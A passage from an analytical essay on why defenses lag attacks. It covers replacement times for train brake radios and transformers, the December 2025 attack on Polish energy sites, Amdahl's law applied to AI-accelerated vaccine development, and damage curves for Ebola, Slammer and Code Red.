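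Smith's estimate of five to seven years implies replacing 10,000 to 14,000 devices a year. Suppose factories can make 20,000 a year, technicians can install 15,000, and railroads can spare enough trains for 12,000. Train availability then limits replacement to 12,000 a year. P is two years, from the choice of protocol in 2025 to first availability in 2027, so L is 2 + 70,000 / 12,000, or 7.8 years. The table shows how L changes under other assumptions.

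| Change | Devices replaced per year | L (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 7.8 |
| Factories double their output | 12,000 | 7.8 |
| Railroads allow twice the downtime | 15,000 | 6.7 |
| All three limits double | 24,000 | 4.9 |
| Railroads replace devices only at the end of a 15-year life | 4,667 | 17.0 |

A second factory saves no time in this example, because the trains are already in service too much to be fitted with everything the first one makes. Allowing more downtime for the trains helps only until the technicians run out of hours.

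Production also takes time to grow. If factories make 3,000 devices in the first year, 6,000 in the second, 9,000 in the third and 12,000 in each later year, replacing all 70,000 takes 7.3 years instead of 5.8, which brings L to 9.3 years.

Protection can lag behind installation too. A new device must still accept the old, insecure messages if the device at the other end of the train is old. If half the devices at each end are new and railroads pair them at random, only a quarter of trains have new devices at both ends. To protect 90 percent of trains, about 95 percent of the devices at each end would have to be new. Railroads could protect trains sooner by pairing new devices with each other, but locomotives and rear units often move between trains.

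### When an attack destroys the equipment

The vulnerable train radios still work until they are replaced, but if an attack destroys equipment, its owner has none to use until a new unit arrives. The transformers in the thermostat attack that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined are the standard example. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build it to order for a particular site.

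In June 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, reported that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks (about one and a half to four years) to arrive. The average wait for transformers had grown from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average waits at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power plants to the grid.

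Much of this wait is time in a queue. In the early 2010s, before the shortage, the Department of Energy reported waits of five to 16 months. A government could therefore speed up a few replacements by moving them ahead of other orders, but not if it needs too many. If factories can supply a country with 400 large transformers a year and an attack destroys 20, priority might cut the wait to about a year. If the attack destroys 800, the last replacements will take at least two years, even if no other customer gets any.

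A grid can lose transformers and still supply power. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility had enough spare capacity elsewhere to reroute electricity and avoid a major blackout. It could repair the damaged transformers instead of replacing them, and it finished in 27 days.

### What the attack on Poland damaged

A cyberattack can also make electronic equipment unusable. On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction.

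At most of the affected farms, the attackers corrupted the firmware of the controllers that grid companies use to supervise the sites. The controllers kept restarting and never became usable. The companies lost remote control, but the farms continued to generate electricity. CERT Polska says the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

Some of the controllers could have checked whether new firmware was genuine, but nobody had switched the feature on. Devices without such a check can suffer permanent damage, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. Operators may then have to replace hardware that a setting or an update might have protected before the attack.

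A smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, recovered quickly. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped its controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which worked because most of the hardware had survived. One controller, which the attackers had used to enter the plant's network, would no longer start even after a reset.

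The number of damaged devices matters as much as the damage to each. Suppose a manufacturer keeps 200 spare controllers and can make 100 more each month. It could replace 30 ruined controllers from stock, but if an attack ruined 3,000, the last replacement would leave the factory after 28 months. A quick recovery from a small attack is therefore a poor guide to L for a large one.

### When a government orders replacement

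CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued in February 2026, sets legal deadlines for American federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices (such as routers and firewalls that connect an organization to the internet) whose makers no longer provide security updates. Agencies had three months to list the ones they had. They have 12 months, until February 2027, to remove devices on a list that CISA compiled, and 18 months, until August 2027, to remove other unsupported edge devices. Within 24 months, they must have a process for continuously finding such devices.

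The order gives these agencies up to 18 months, even though they can buy replacements that are already on sale and makers usually announce years ahead when support will end. It does not bind private companies, which own most American infrastructure. Eighteen months is therefore likely to be too short an estimate when the replacement has not been designed yet.

Military equipment can take decades to replace. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The United States plans to buy twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and are useful as a deterrent because they are hard to find. In this scenario, before the last submarine is first deployed, sensing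 technology is already fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a prediction. It concerns the state of the science, and a rival would still have to manufacture sensors and place them across an ocean, which could take years. The navy might also refit its submarines with decoys or quieter machinery. The example is most useful as a warning about purchases that assume a threat will develop slowly. If a fleet took decades to build, its owner can't replace it in the few years a sudden advance might allow.

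### Protecting equipment that nobody can replace yet

Engineers who run old equipment often reply that it doesn't need replacing immediately. They can isolate it from other networks, watch it for signs of attack and run it by hand if the electronics fail. If one of these measures protects enough targets, L may be days instead of years.

Isolation reduces the number of people who can reach a flaw. An attacker needs physical access to exploit the S7-1500, so keeping it in a locked room that only a few trusted staff can enter removes much of the risk. Isolation does nothing for a train radio, which has to receive signals over the open air. CISA's general advice in the train advisory includes firewalls and secure remote access, but neither blocks a signal sent from beside the track to the device on the last car.

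Networks that look isolated may also have connections that their owners overlook. The attackers reached the smaller Polish heating plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its equipment. The network was separate from the internet but allowed any device on it to contact any other. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route. It found that the configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises plants to trust a private network they don't control no more than the internet. Malware can reach even a network with no outside connection. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive.

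Monitoring works if someone can respond before the harm is done. At the large Polish heating plant, security software recognized the data-destroying program and blocked it, although intruders had first entered the network months earlier. At the smaller plant, maintenance was under way and the staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. They began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. On a train, an alarm that recognizes a false brake command may sound only after the brakes have responded, though it could still warn other trains.

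Manual operation keeps a service running without the electronics, as it did in Ukraine in 2015, but it needs trained people at each site, and substations at wind and solar farms are usually unstaffed. Suppose a grid company has 200 technicians and needs five to keep one substation running around the clock. It can run 40 substations by hand, which is enough if an attack hits 30, but an attack on 300 would leave 260 unstaffed. Crews also get tired, and a company that automated its plants 20 years ago may have few people who remember how to run them without computers.

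Railroads have a fallback of this kind. American safety rules allow a freight train that goes no faster than 30 miles per hour and avoids steep grades to run without a rear device that can apply the brakes. Railroads could start running trains this way within days, long before the new radios arrive. But slower trains carry less freight each day, and trains that cross mountains would need another solution.

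## Separating delays that AI can shorten from those it cannot

One can sort the steps of an attack or a defense by asking whether unlimited expert thought, available at once, would shorten each one. Writing an exploit from a published patch used to take weeks, nearly all of it spent thinking. Replacing the radios on American freight trains would take years even if engineers could design the new ones instantly.

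| Kind of delay | Examples | Would unlimited thought shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Designing a vaccine, finding a software flaw, analyzing trial data | Yes, to almost nothing |
| Waiting for nature | An immune response, the standard 14-day sterility test, infections that must occur before a trial can show efficacy | Not directly |
| Throughput | Factories filling vials, crews installing controllers | Only until machines and crews are fully busy |
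| Transport | Blood samples going to a distant laboratory, a transformer crossing an ocean | Slightly, through better routes |
| Consent, law and trust | Volunteers joining a trial, a court granting an order, a hospital agreeing to restart its computers | The paperwork, but not people's willingness |

The test is whether unlimited thought would remove a delay, and it works best on small steps. Suppose a regulator takes 60 days to review a vaccine application, spending 40 reading the data and 20 waiting for outside advisers to meet. Unlimited thought would remove only the reading time. Classifying the whole review as a legal delay would hide the up to 40 days that AI could save. The test counts whatever thought cannot remove as physical, which includes a minister's reluctance as well as a slow cell culture.

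Several kinds of delay can affect a single step. Aurélia Nguyen, deputy head of the vaccine funder CEPI, told Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that nobody knew how long the Ebola vaccine trials would take to give an answer, because nobody knew how far or fast the outbreak would spread. She also expected more than 100 armed groups in the region to cause problems with security, transport and trust. A better vaccine design would not have prevented the delays caused by armed groups.

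### How Amdahl's law limits the gain

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The rule named after him applies to any process in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. If thinking takes up a share f of the original time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

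1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

As k grows without limit, the overall speedup approaches 1 / (1 − f). If thinking takes up half of a process's time, speeding up the thinking can at most double the speed of the whole process.

The next table applies the law to a vaccine that takes 400 days to field. The shares are invented for illustration, and all the days lie on the critical path.

| Kind of delay | Share | Days without AI | Days at k = 10 | Days with k unlimited |
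|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting for nature | 35% | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Throughput | 20% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Transport | 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Consent, law and trust | 15% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 100% | 400 | 310 | 300 |

If AI makes thinking ten times as fast (k = 10), the vaccine arrives 1.29 times as fast. With instant thinking, the vaccine arrives 1.33 times as fast, which saves only ten more days. Cutting the time spent waiting on natural processes by a tenth would save 14 days.

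By contrast, a 40-day attack that includes 36 days of thinking takes 7.6 days at k = 10, more than five times as fast. This is why equal acceleration can widen the exposure window when both sides start together.

The result depends on how much of the delay is spent on reasoning, which is hard to estimate from past cases. Design took two of the 342 days before regulators authorized Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, but people also had to think while they planned trials, checked data and reviewed applications. Pfizer's COVID-19 trial provides a rare measurement of one such task. The company says a machine-learning tool helped it get the trial data ready for review 22 hours after the trial reached its target number of cases, a job that usually took about 30 days.

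The tool made one step about 33 times faster. Pfizer's vaccine received American authorization 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. If the tool saved 29 days on the critical path, it shortened the program by about 8 percent. The figures come from Pfizer, but the pattern matches what Amdahl's law predicts.

### When better thinking removes the waiting

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay fixed. A clever enough planner might change or eliminate them, so the simple split into cognitive and physical parts can underestimate what AI could do.

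In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. Suppose a vaccine trial has two equal groups, and the unvaccinated group has five cases a week. If the vaccine prevents half of all cases, researchers need about 70 cases in total to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it works at all, which takes about nine weeks. If it prevents 90 percent, they need only about nine cases, which takes less than two weeks. A better-designed vaccine can therefore shorten the wait for cases by more than seven weeks.

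Other requirements can become the main source of delay. For COVID-19 vaccines, American regulators wanted half the trial participants to have at least two months of safety follow-up after their last dose, so even a nearly perfect vaccine would have had to wait for that data.

Researchers can also run a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for natural infections. This avoids most of the wait, but volunteers must consent to being infected. Such a trial is hard to justify for a disease with no reliable treatment, and results in healthy young adults may not hold for old or sick people.

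A developer can also save time by spending money to start manufacturing before the trial ends. In the illustrative schedule, moving 60 of the 80 days of production into the trial period would cut the total at k = 10 from 310 days to 250. Early doses are wasted if the vaccine fails, so early manufacturing is easier to fund when the developer can better predict success. If the early doses cost $200 million and the vaccine has a 40 percent chance of working, the expected waste is $120 million. At an 80 percent chance, it is $40 million.

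Prediction also reduces the number of failed attempts. If each candidate takes 200 days to test and half fail, a developer who tests one at a time needs 400 days on average to find one that works. With an 80 percent success rate, the average falls to 250 days, although each test still takes 200 days.

Sometimes the best way to shorten a delay is to choose another defense. A vaccine works only after the body has made antibodies, but an injection of ready-made antibodies can start protecting people almost at once. In November 2020, American regulators authorized bamlanivimab, an antibody treatment for COVID-19, 32 days before they authorized the first vaccine. But it was given by infusion to people who were already infected, so it could not replace vaccinating a population. In April 2021, regulators withdrew permission to use it alone because new variants resisted it.

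All these savings require someone to accept the new schedule. A regulator has to trust the smaller trial, and a funder has to pay for doses that may be thrown away. Even with unlimited thought, an AI may find the faster plan but fail to get anyone to agree to it.

### What AI has contributed so far

In 2025, AI contributed most clearly to the design and prediction stages of developing countermeasures. Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that AI agents, with some human guidance, had designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two showed improved binding to recent variants. A treatment would still need animal tests, manufacturing and human trials.

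Influenza vaccines take so long to make that WHO has to recommend strains months before the season starts. Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues developed VaxSeer, a model that tries to predict which vaccine strain will best match the viruses circulating by then. In a test on ten past seasons, its choices for H3N2, a major type of influenza, scored better than WHO's in nine. If that holds up in future seasons, factories could make a better-matched vaccine without speeding up production. The study did not measure whether VaxSeer would save any days in fielding a defense.

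The best-documented time savings in the 2026 Ebola response came from earlier preparation. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved fast* credits trial protocols written in advance, reusable vaccine platforms, existing partnerships and a production line that the Serum Institute could use immediately. It does not list AI. Modern software may well have helped with individual tasks, but nobody has shown that it changed the date of a trial.

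Some of the savings were also smaller than they look. The secretariat compares two different kinds of trial. The first human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine began dosing ten weeks after the emergency declaration, while the efficacy trials in the earlier West African epidemic began six months after that epidemic's declaration. The efficacy trial in Bunia opened 159 days after the 2026 declaration, only about three weeks sooner than in West Africa, and gave its first dose of a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo even later.

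Testing improved much more. According to the secretariat, capacity rose from 30 tests a day to 3,000 within eight weeks, while the number of laboratories grew from two to 19. The average laboratory could therefore run about ten times as many tests. Throughput can grow quickly when suitable machines already exist and someone only has to deploy them, but transformers and vaccine plants are harder to add.

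### How long the physical limits last

Amodei assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. He still expects it to be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as law, and the laws of physics. He calls the benefit of extra thought the "marginal returns to intelligence". A biologist waiting for cells to grow gains little from being cleverer, just as an air force with no spare planes gains nothing from more pilots.

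Missing data and chaos can limit what thought alone can reveal, as well as delay it. If nobody has measured which antibody level protects people from a new virus, even unlimited thought may not reveal it, so someone has to run the experiment.

Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time. It might develop cell experiments that replace animal tests, or reduce the need for trials. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very skeptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

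He also argues that past delays were partly failures of imagination. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Counting those years as laboratory time would overestimate how much of the delay was physical.

How quickly a vaccine can be approved depends heavily on what evidence people accept. By Amodei's count, regulators approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough. If he is counting from the first injection, in March 2020, two months ends in May, before Moderna's efficacy trial had started. Faster analysis could not have produced data from that trial by then, so approval would have had to rest on something else, such as antibody levels or a challenge trial.

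In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best humans. In a footnote quoted in the same discussion, Amodei writes that he expects AI to keep getting smarter and factors other than intelligence to eventually limit its effect. The disagreement matters here because a much smarter AI might find a defense that needs no trial or factory, and k can't represent this since it measures only speed.

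If Amodei is right, defenders may be in the most danger soon after AI speeds up thinking, before better experimental methods have shortened the slow steps. An attacker who works with living things faces many of the same laboratory delays but doesn't need a regulator's approval or volunteers' consent, so legal limits fall mostly on the defender.

### Who has to wait for organizations to change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more weight on institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through society as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

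One of their precedents is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Owners saw large gains only after they laid out factories around production lines and managers changed how they organized and trained workers. A hospital may similarly get little from an AI security tool until someone changes who is allowed to restart the computers.

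Narayanan and Kapoor also give a medical example of why caution takes time. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor suspected an infection. If an AI system predicted which vaccines were safe, regulators would have good reason to check it for errors like this before letting it replace a trial.

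They argue that some learning is slow because experiments on people can cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can kill. Ajeya Cotra, summarizing the idea to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, says that developers have to wait for real-world data and that people may not want to be test subjects. An attacker can likewise rehearse on a copy of a power company's network, but the company has to keep supplying electricity while it changes the real one.

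This account seems reassuring about sudden economic change but much less so about defense. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. If so, whatever slows the spread of AI through hospitals and utilities delays defenders but barely affects a small criminal group. A rival state is in between because its armed forces and agencies also have to change how they work.

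Kapoor and Narayanan don't conclude that attackers will win. Biological attackers still have to get materials, use specialized equipment and learn practical skills, and defenders can obstruct each step. In computer security, automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers briefly had the upper hand in the early days of the internet. They warn that AI might upset the balance again, which would put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

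Their precedent applies best to software makers, who can search and repair their own code. Water companies use that code but can't repair it, and the tools don't speed up their maintenance schedules.

### If robots do the physical work

Both accounts so far treat factories and crews as slow, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, think AI could speed these up too. They describe an "industrial explosion" that starts with AI directing human workers and continues with robots building more robots. They estimate that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology.

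AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure by another method. It argues that AI able to do all cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery is relatively easy to build. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, it calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year instead of every few decades.

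Doubling output every year helps most with defenses that take several years. A country that needs 70,000 new controllers and can make and install 12,000 a year would take 5.8 years at a constant rate, but 2.3 years if the rate doubled steadily every year. The saving is smaller for shorter tasks. Making 16 billion vaccine doses at 40 million a day takes 400 days, or 298 days if the rate doubles yearly from the first day.

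The growth also takes time to help. A country attacked in the first month of an industrial explosion has hardly more factories than it had the month before. And robots don't speed up an immune response. In the illustrative vaccine schedule, 200 days would remain even if thinking, manufacturing, vaccination and transport were all instant, and all of that time would be spent waiting for natural processes or for people to agree.

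Attackers could use the same factories. This would make little difference to a software attack, but it might greatly speed up preparations for a drone attack, since building the fleet is most of the work. Rapid industrial growth therefore favors whichever side has to manufacture more, which is often the defender.

### Which evidence would separate these views

Better scores on AI tests can't settle the disagreement. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough should not make readers more skeptical of their view, nor should a disappointing model make them more sympathetic to it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many limits lie outside the AI system and AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They and their critics have been trying to agree on indicators that would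 distinguish the two views.

The useful evidence for judging the argument from slow defenses is how long whole tasks take in calendar time. In computer security, these times so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that attackers can skip organizational adoption. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws and writing some exploits, while repairs have lagged far behind.

This evidence covers only a short period, before most organizations had reorganized around AI. Amodei could fairly reply that he expects the limits to loosen over years. His view would gain support if a regulator accepted an AI-assisted cell model in place of an animal test, or licensed a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus without waiting for an ordinary efficacy trial. The time from identifying a pathogen to authorization would then fall by months, which faster design alone can't achieve.

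The Ebola outbreak doesn't show such a fall. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo took about as long to reach its efficacy trial as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine had, despite six years of progress in AI. However, AI may have saved time that conflict and a lack of money then used up.

The signs of an industrial explosion would be physical, such as shorter waits for large transformers despite growing demand, and less time needed to build and equip a factory. In 2025, the average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks. That doesn't refute Davidson and Hadshar, who describe what would follow once AI could do nearly all cognitive work, but a defender planning for an attack next year should expect waits of that length.

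## Converting days without a defense into damage

The damage an attack does depends on both the length of the exposure window, X, and how harm builds up during it. Three simple curves cover most cases. In exponential growth, victims create more victims, so their number doubles every d days. In rapid saturation, the attack soon hits nearly every target it can reach. In steady accumulation, the attack does about the same amount of harm every day.

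The table applies each curve to a hypothetical attack. N₀ is the number of victims at the start, K is the number of possible victims, and r is the number harmed per day. The first two attacks each start with 10 victims. That number doubles every five days in the first attack and every eight hours in the second, which has only 100,000 possible victims. The third attack harms 500 victims a day.

| Curve | Victims after X days | X = 10 | X = 30 | X = 60 |
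|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | N₀ × 2^(X/d) | 40 | 640 | 40,960 |
| Rapid saturation | K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−X/d)) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Steady accumulation | r × X | 5,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

Cutting the window from 60 days to 30 spares about 40,300 victims in the first attack, none in the second and 15,000 in the third. Cutting it from 30 days to 10 spares only 600 in the first attack but 10,000 in the third.

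Exponential growth is the early part of the saturation curve. While the number of victims is far below K, the two formulas give almost the same result. No attack can double forever, so a forecast based on doubling eventually fails, possibly long before the attack runs out of victims.

### Doubling times in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

*Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) derives exponential growth from a standard model of epidemics. Each infectious person infects β others per day, and infectious people recover at a rate γ. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infectious people grows at the rate β − γ, so the doubling time is

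d = ln 2 / (β − γ)

If β is 0.15 and γ is 0.10, each infected person infects 1.5 others in total, and infections double every 14 days. Isolating patients or making burials safer lowers β. Lowering it by a fifth lengthens the doubling time to 35 days, and lowering it by a third stops the growth.

Confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from 2,905 on July 22, 2026, to 5,514 on August 22. The later count comes from *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), a bulletin from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists. The doubling time over those 31 days was about 34 days (31 × ln 2 / ln(5,514 / 2,905)).

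In early December, allAfrica reported a Congolese count of 12,254 without saying which day it covered. If it covered December 2, the doubling time since August 22 was 89 days. WHO's more clearly dated count, quoted in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026), was 12,366 on November 29, which gives a doubling time of 85 days.

If cases had kept doubling every 34 days from August on, they would have reached about 42,000 by November 29, more than three times the actual count. Vaccines can't explain the difference. ESCMID wrote in late August that none had been shown to work against the virus, and the Tumaini trial had no results by November 29. The outbreak hadn't run out of people to infect either, since the affected provinces have millions of inhabitants.

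The response and changes in people's behavior are more likely reasons. In mid-November, the joint statement *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that health teams had controlled most of the early centers of the outbreak, including Mongbwalu. New cases had halved in Bunia, and almost 90 percent of registered deaths were followed by a safe burial. But the disease had reached new areas, which kept the national number of new cases high.

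### What the totals hide

The number of new cases per day shows another problem with the forecast. The table adds counts for mid-June from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), for July 1 from WHO, for September 23 from The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026), and for November 3 from ThisDay's *Ebola* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | New confirmed cases per day | Doubling time of the total (days) |
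|---|---|---|
| About June 18 to July 1 | 43 | 18 |
| July 1 to July 22 | 69 | 21 |
| July 22 to August 22 | 84 | 34 |
| August 22 to September 23 | 74 | 62 |
| September 23 to November 3 | 68 | 94 |
| November 3 to November 29 | 65 | 122 |

Between June and August, new cases per day nearly doubled, so the outbreak was not slowing, even though the doubling time of the total lengthened from 18 days to 34. After September, the doubling time kept lengthening while new cases per day barely changed, because a total that grows by the same amount each day takes longer and longer to double.

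The total was already growing this way when the 34-day figure applied. *Ebola en RDC : un record de 567 nouveaux cas en une semaine* (Doğansoy, 2026) gives 3,748 cases for August 1, and WHO gives 4,665 for August 12. Over that month-long interval, new cases averaged 84 a day until August 1, 83 a day from then until August 12, and 85 a day afterward. A forecast that assumed 84 new cases a day would have predicted about 13,800 cases by November 29, which is only 12 percent too high.

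Cumulative counts also respond weakly to changes in the current rate of spread. Suppose new cases had halved on August 22, from 84 a day to 42. A month later, the total would have been 6,816 instead of 8,118, a difference of 16 percent, so someone watching only the total could easily miss that new cases had halved.

Corrections to the records can also distort the rate. The count jumped from 2,536 to 2,905 in one day when officials reconciled the provincial and national databases, according to Europa Press' *Los muertos por ébola en RDC aumentan hasta los casi 1.300*. Xinhua's *RDC/Ebola : près de 3.000 cas confirmés* (2026) reported that only 97 of those 369 cases were new in the previous 24 hours, so about 270 were older cases that the national count had missed. Without them, the average for July 1 to July 22 falls from 69 new cases a day to 56. Starting the next interval on July 21, just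 before the correction, would shorten its doubling time from 34 days to 29.

Official counts miss many infections. WHO has said the outbreak could be two to four times as large as the official figures suggest, according to Reuters' *Nearly 3,000 confirmed infected with Ebola in Congo after data review* (2026). If officials always miss the same share, the doubling time doesn't change. But WHO thought part of the rise in August came from wider surveillance, better testing and clearing of backlogs. If officials were finding one case in four on July 22 and one in three on August 22, the true total rose from 11,620 to 16,542, and its doubling time was 61 days, not the 34 days calculated from official counts.

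The error can also go in the opposite direction. The Rio Times reported that Jean Kaseya, who heads Africa CDC, said in November that more than 80 percent of new cases were in people who were not on contact lists. The steady autumn numbers may therefore partly reflect how many cases health teams could find.

The choice of curve greatly changes the apparent value of a faster vaccine. Under the August forecast, the last day before November 29 would have added about 870 confirmed cases. It actually added about 65, so a planner using the forecast would have overvalued saving that day by a factor of about 13.

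### A worm that finished before anyone could respond

The Slammer computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread on January 25, 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

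The same researchers identified about 75,000 infected machines in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) and believe there were more. Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but even the earliest blocks came long after it had reached almost every machine it could infect.

With K at 75,000, one infected machine at the start and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the saturation formula gives 2 minutes 18 seconds to infect half the machines and 2 minutes 45 seconds to infect 90 percent. The real worm probably took somewhat longer to finish because its own traffic clogged the networks. Shortening the fielding time L from days to hours would have prevented almost no infections. Only a defense already in place could have protected these machines. Microsoft had released a patch the year before, but their owners had not installed it.

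Blocking the traffic was still useful after infections had saturated. Slammer carried no code meant to damage anything, and most of the harm came from the flood of messages it sent, which contributed to canceled flights and cash machine failures. The disruption continued until network operators stopped the flood. Infections and hours of service lost can thus follow different curves in the same attack, and a defense that comes too late to limit infections may still reduce the loss of service.

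A slower worm leaves time to respond. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, with the number of infections doubling about every 37 minutes. If it began on one machine, the formula gives about 850 infections after six hours and nearly all 359,000 after a day. Cutting the response time from a day to six hours would have prevented almost all of these infections, but it would have made no difference against Slammer.

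### Harm that builds up steadily

In long-running espionage, damage builds up at a roughly steady rate. Suppose an intruder copies five gigabytes of weapons designs each day. Over 122 days, the median stay Mandiant found for espionage, that comes to 610 gigabytes. Finding the intruder 30 days sooner protects 150 gigabytes, with each day protecting the same amount.

Damage often doesn't build up at a constant rate, though. An intruder who takes the most valuable files first does most of the harm in the first few days, even if the copying continues for a year.

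Damage from sabotage can also accumulate. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010. If the losses were spread evenly over six months, discovering the malware a month earlier would have saved about 170 machines. The effect on Iran's uranium production also depended on how quickly it replaced the broken centrifuges.

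By autumn, the Ebola outbreak was also following this curve. There were 400 to 500 new cases a week in mid-November, so stopping transmission one week sooner would have prevented about that many. But the number of new cases stays steady only while each patient infects about one other person. If fighting drives health workers out of a city and that average rises to 1.5, exponential growth can begin again.

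### What a vaccine in 100 days might have saved

The best estimate of the benefit of a faster vaccine comes from a reconstruction of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) fitted a transmission model to excess deaths (those above the number expected in normal times) in 180 countries and territories. They left out China because the epidemic began there and its large population would have strongly affected the result.

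They then simulated the pandemic again with vaccination beginning on April 20, 2020, 100 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. Each country started vaccinating 232 days earlier than it really had and kept its actual pace. In this simulation, the earlier start prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (95 percent credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57 percent of the excess deaths in that period.

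The result depends heavily on what else would have changed. The main estimate assumes that governments kept their restrictions unchanged even though more people were protected. When Barnsley and colleagues let countries lift restrictions as vaccination progressed, prevented deaths fell to 5.76 million, but the average country had 70 fewer days of restrictions. When they kept the historical restrictions but added enough manufacturing and stronger health systems, prevented deaths rose to 11.01 million.

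The model also assumes the virus would have evolved as it did. Barnsley and colleagues note that wider vaccination might have slowed the appearance of new variants, or that immune-evading variants might have appeared sooner. The study also doesn't assess whether anyone could have tested a vaccine and produced enough doses by April 2020, three months before Moderna's efficacy trial began. CEPI, which launched the 100 Days Mission, funded the study and so has an interest in a large estimate, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

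Dividing 8.33 million by 232 gives an average of about 36,000 deaths prevented per day saved, but the benefit varies widely between countries. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.80 million of the deaths prevented and high-income countries for 1.33 million. Rich countries had vaccinated many of their people before they relaxed restrictions. India and several other countries had not reached high coverage when the delta variant arrived in 2021, so an earlier start would have protected many more people before their deadliest wave. Low-income countries accounted for 0.26 million, partly because their populations are smaller and younger.

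### Finding the part of the curve that matters

Before putting a value on a day saved, one has to find which part of the damage curve the window covers. If H(X) is the total harm after a window of X days, shortening the window by s days prevents

H(X) − H(X − s)

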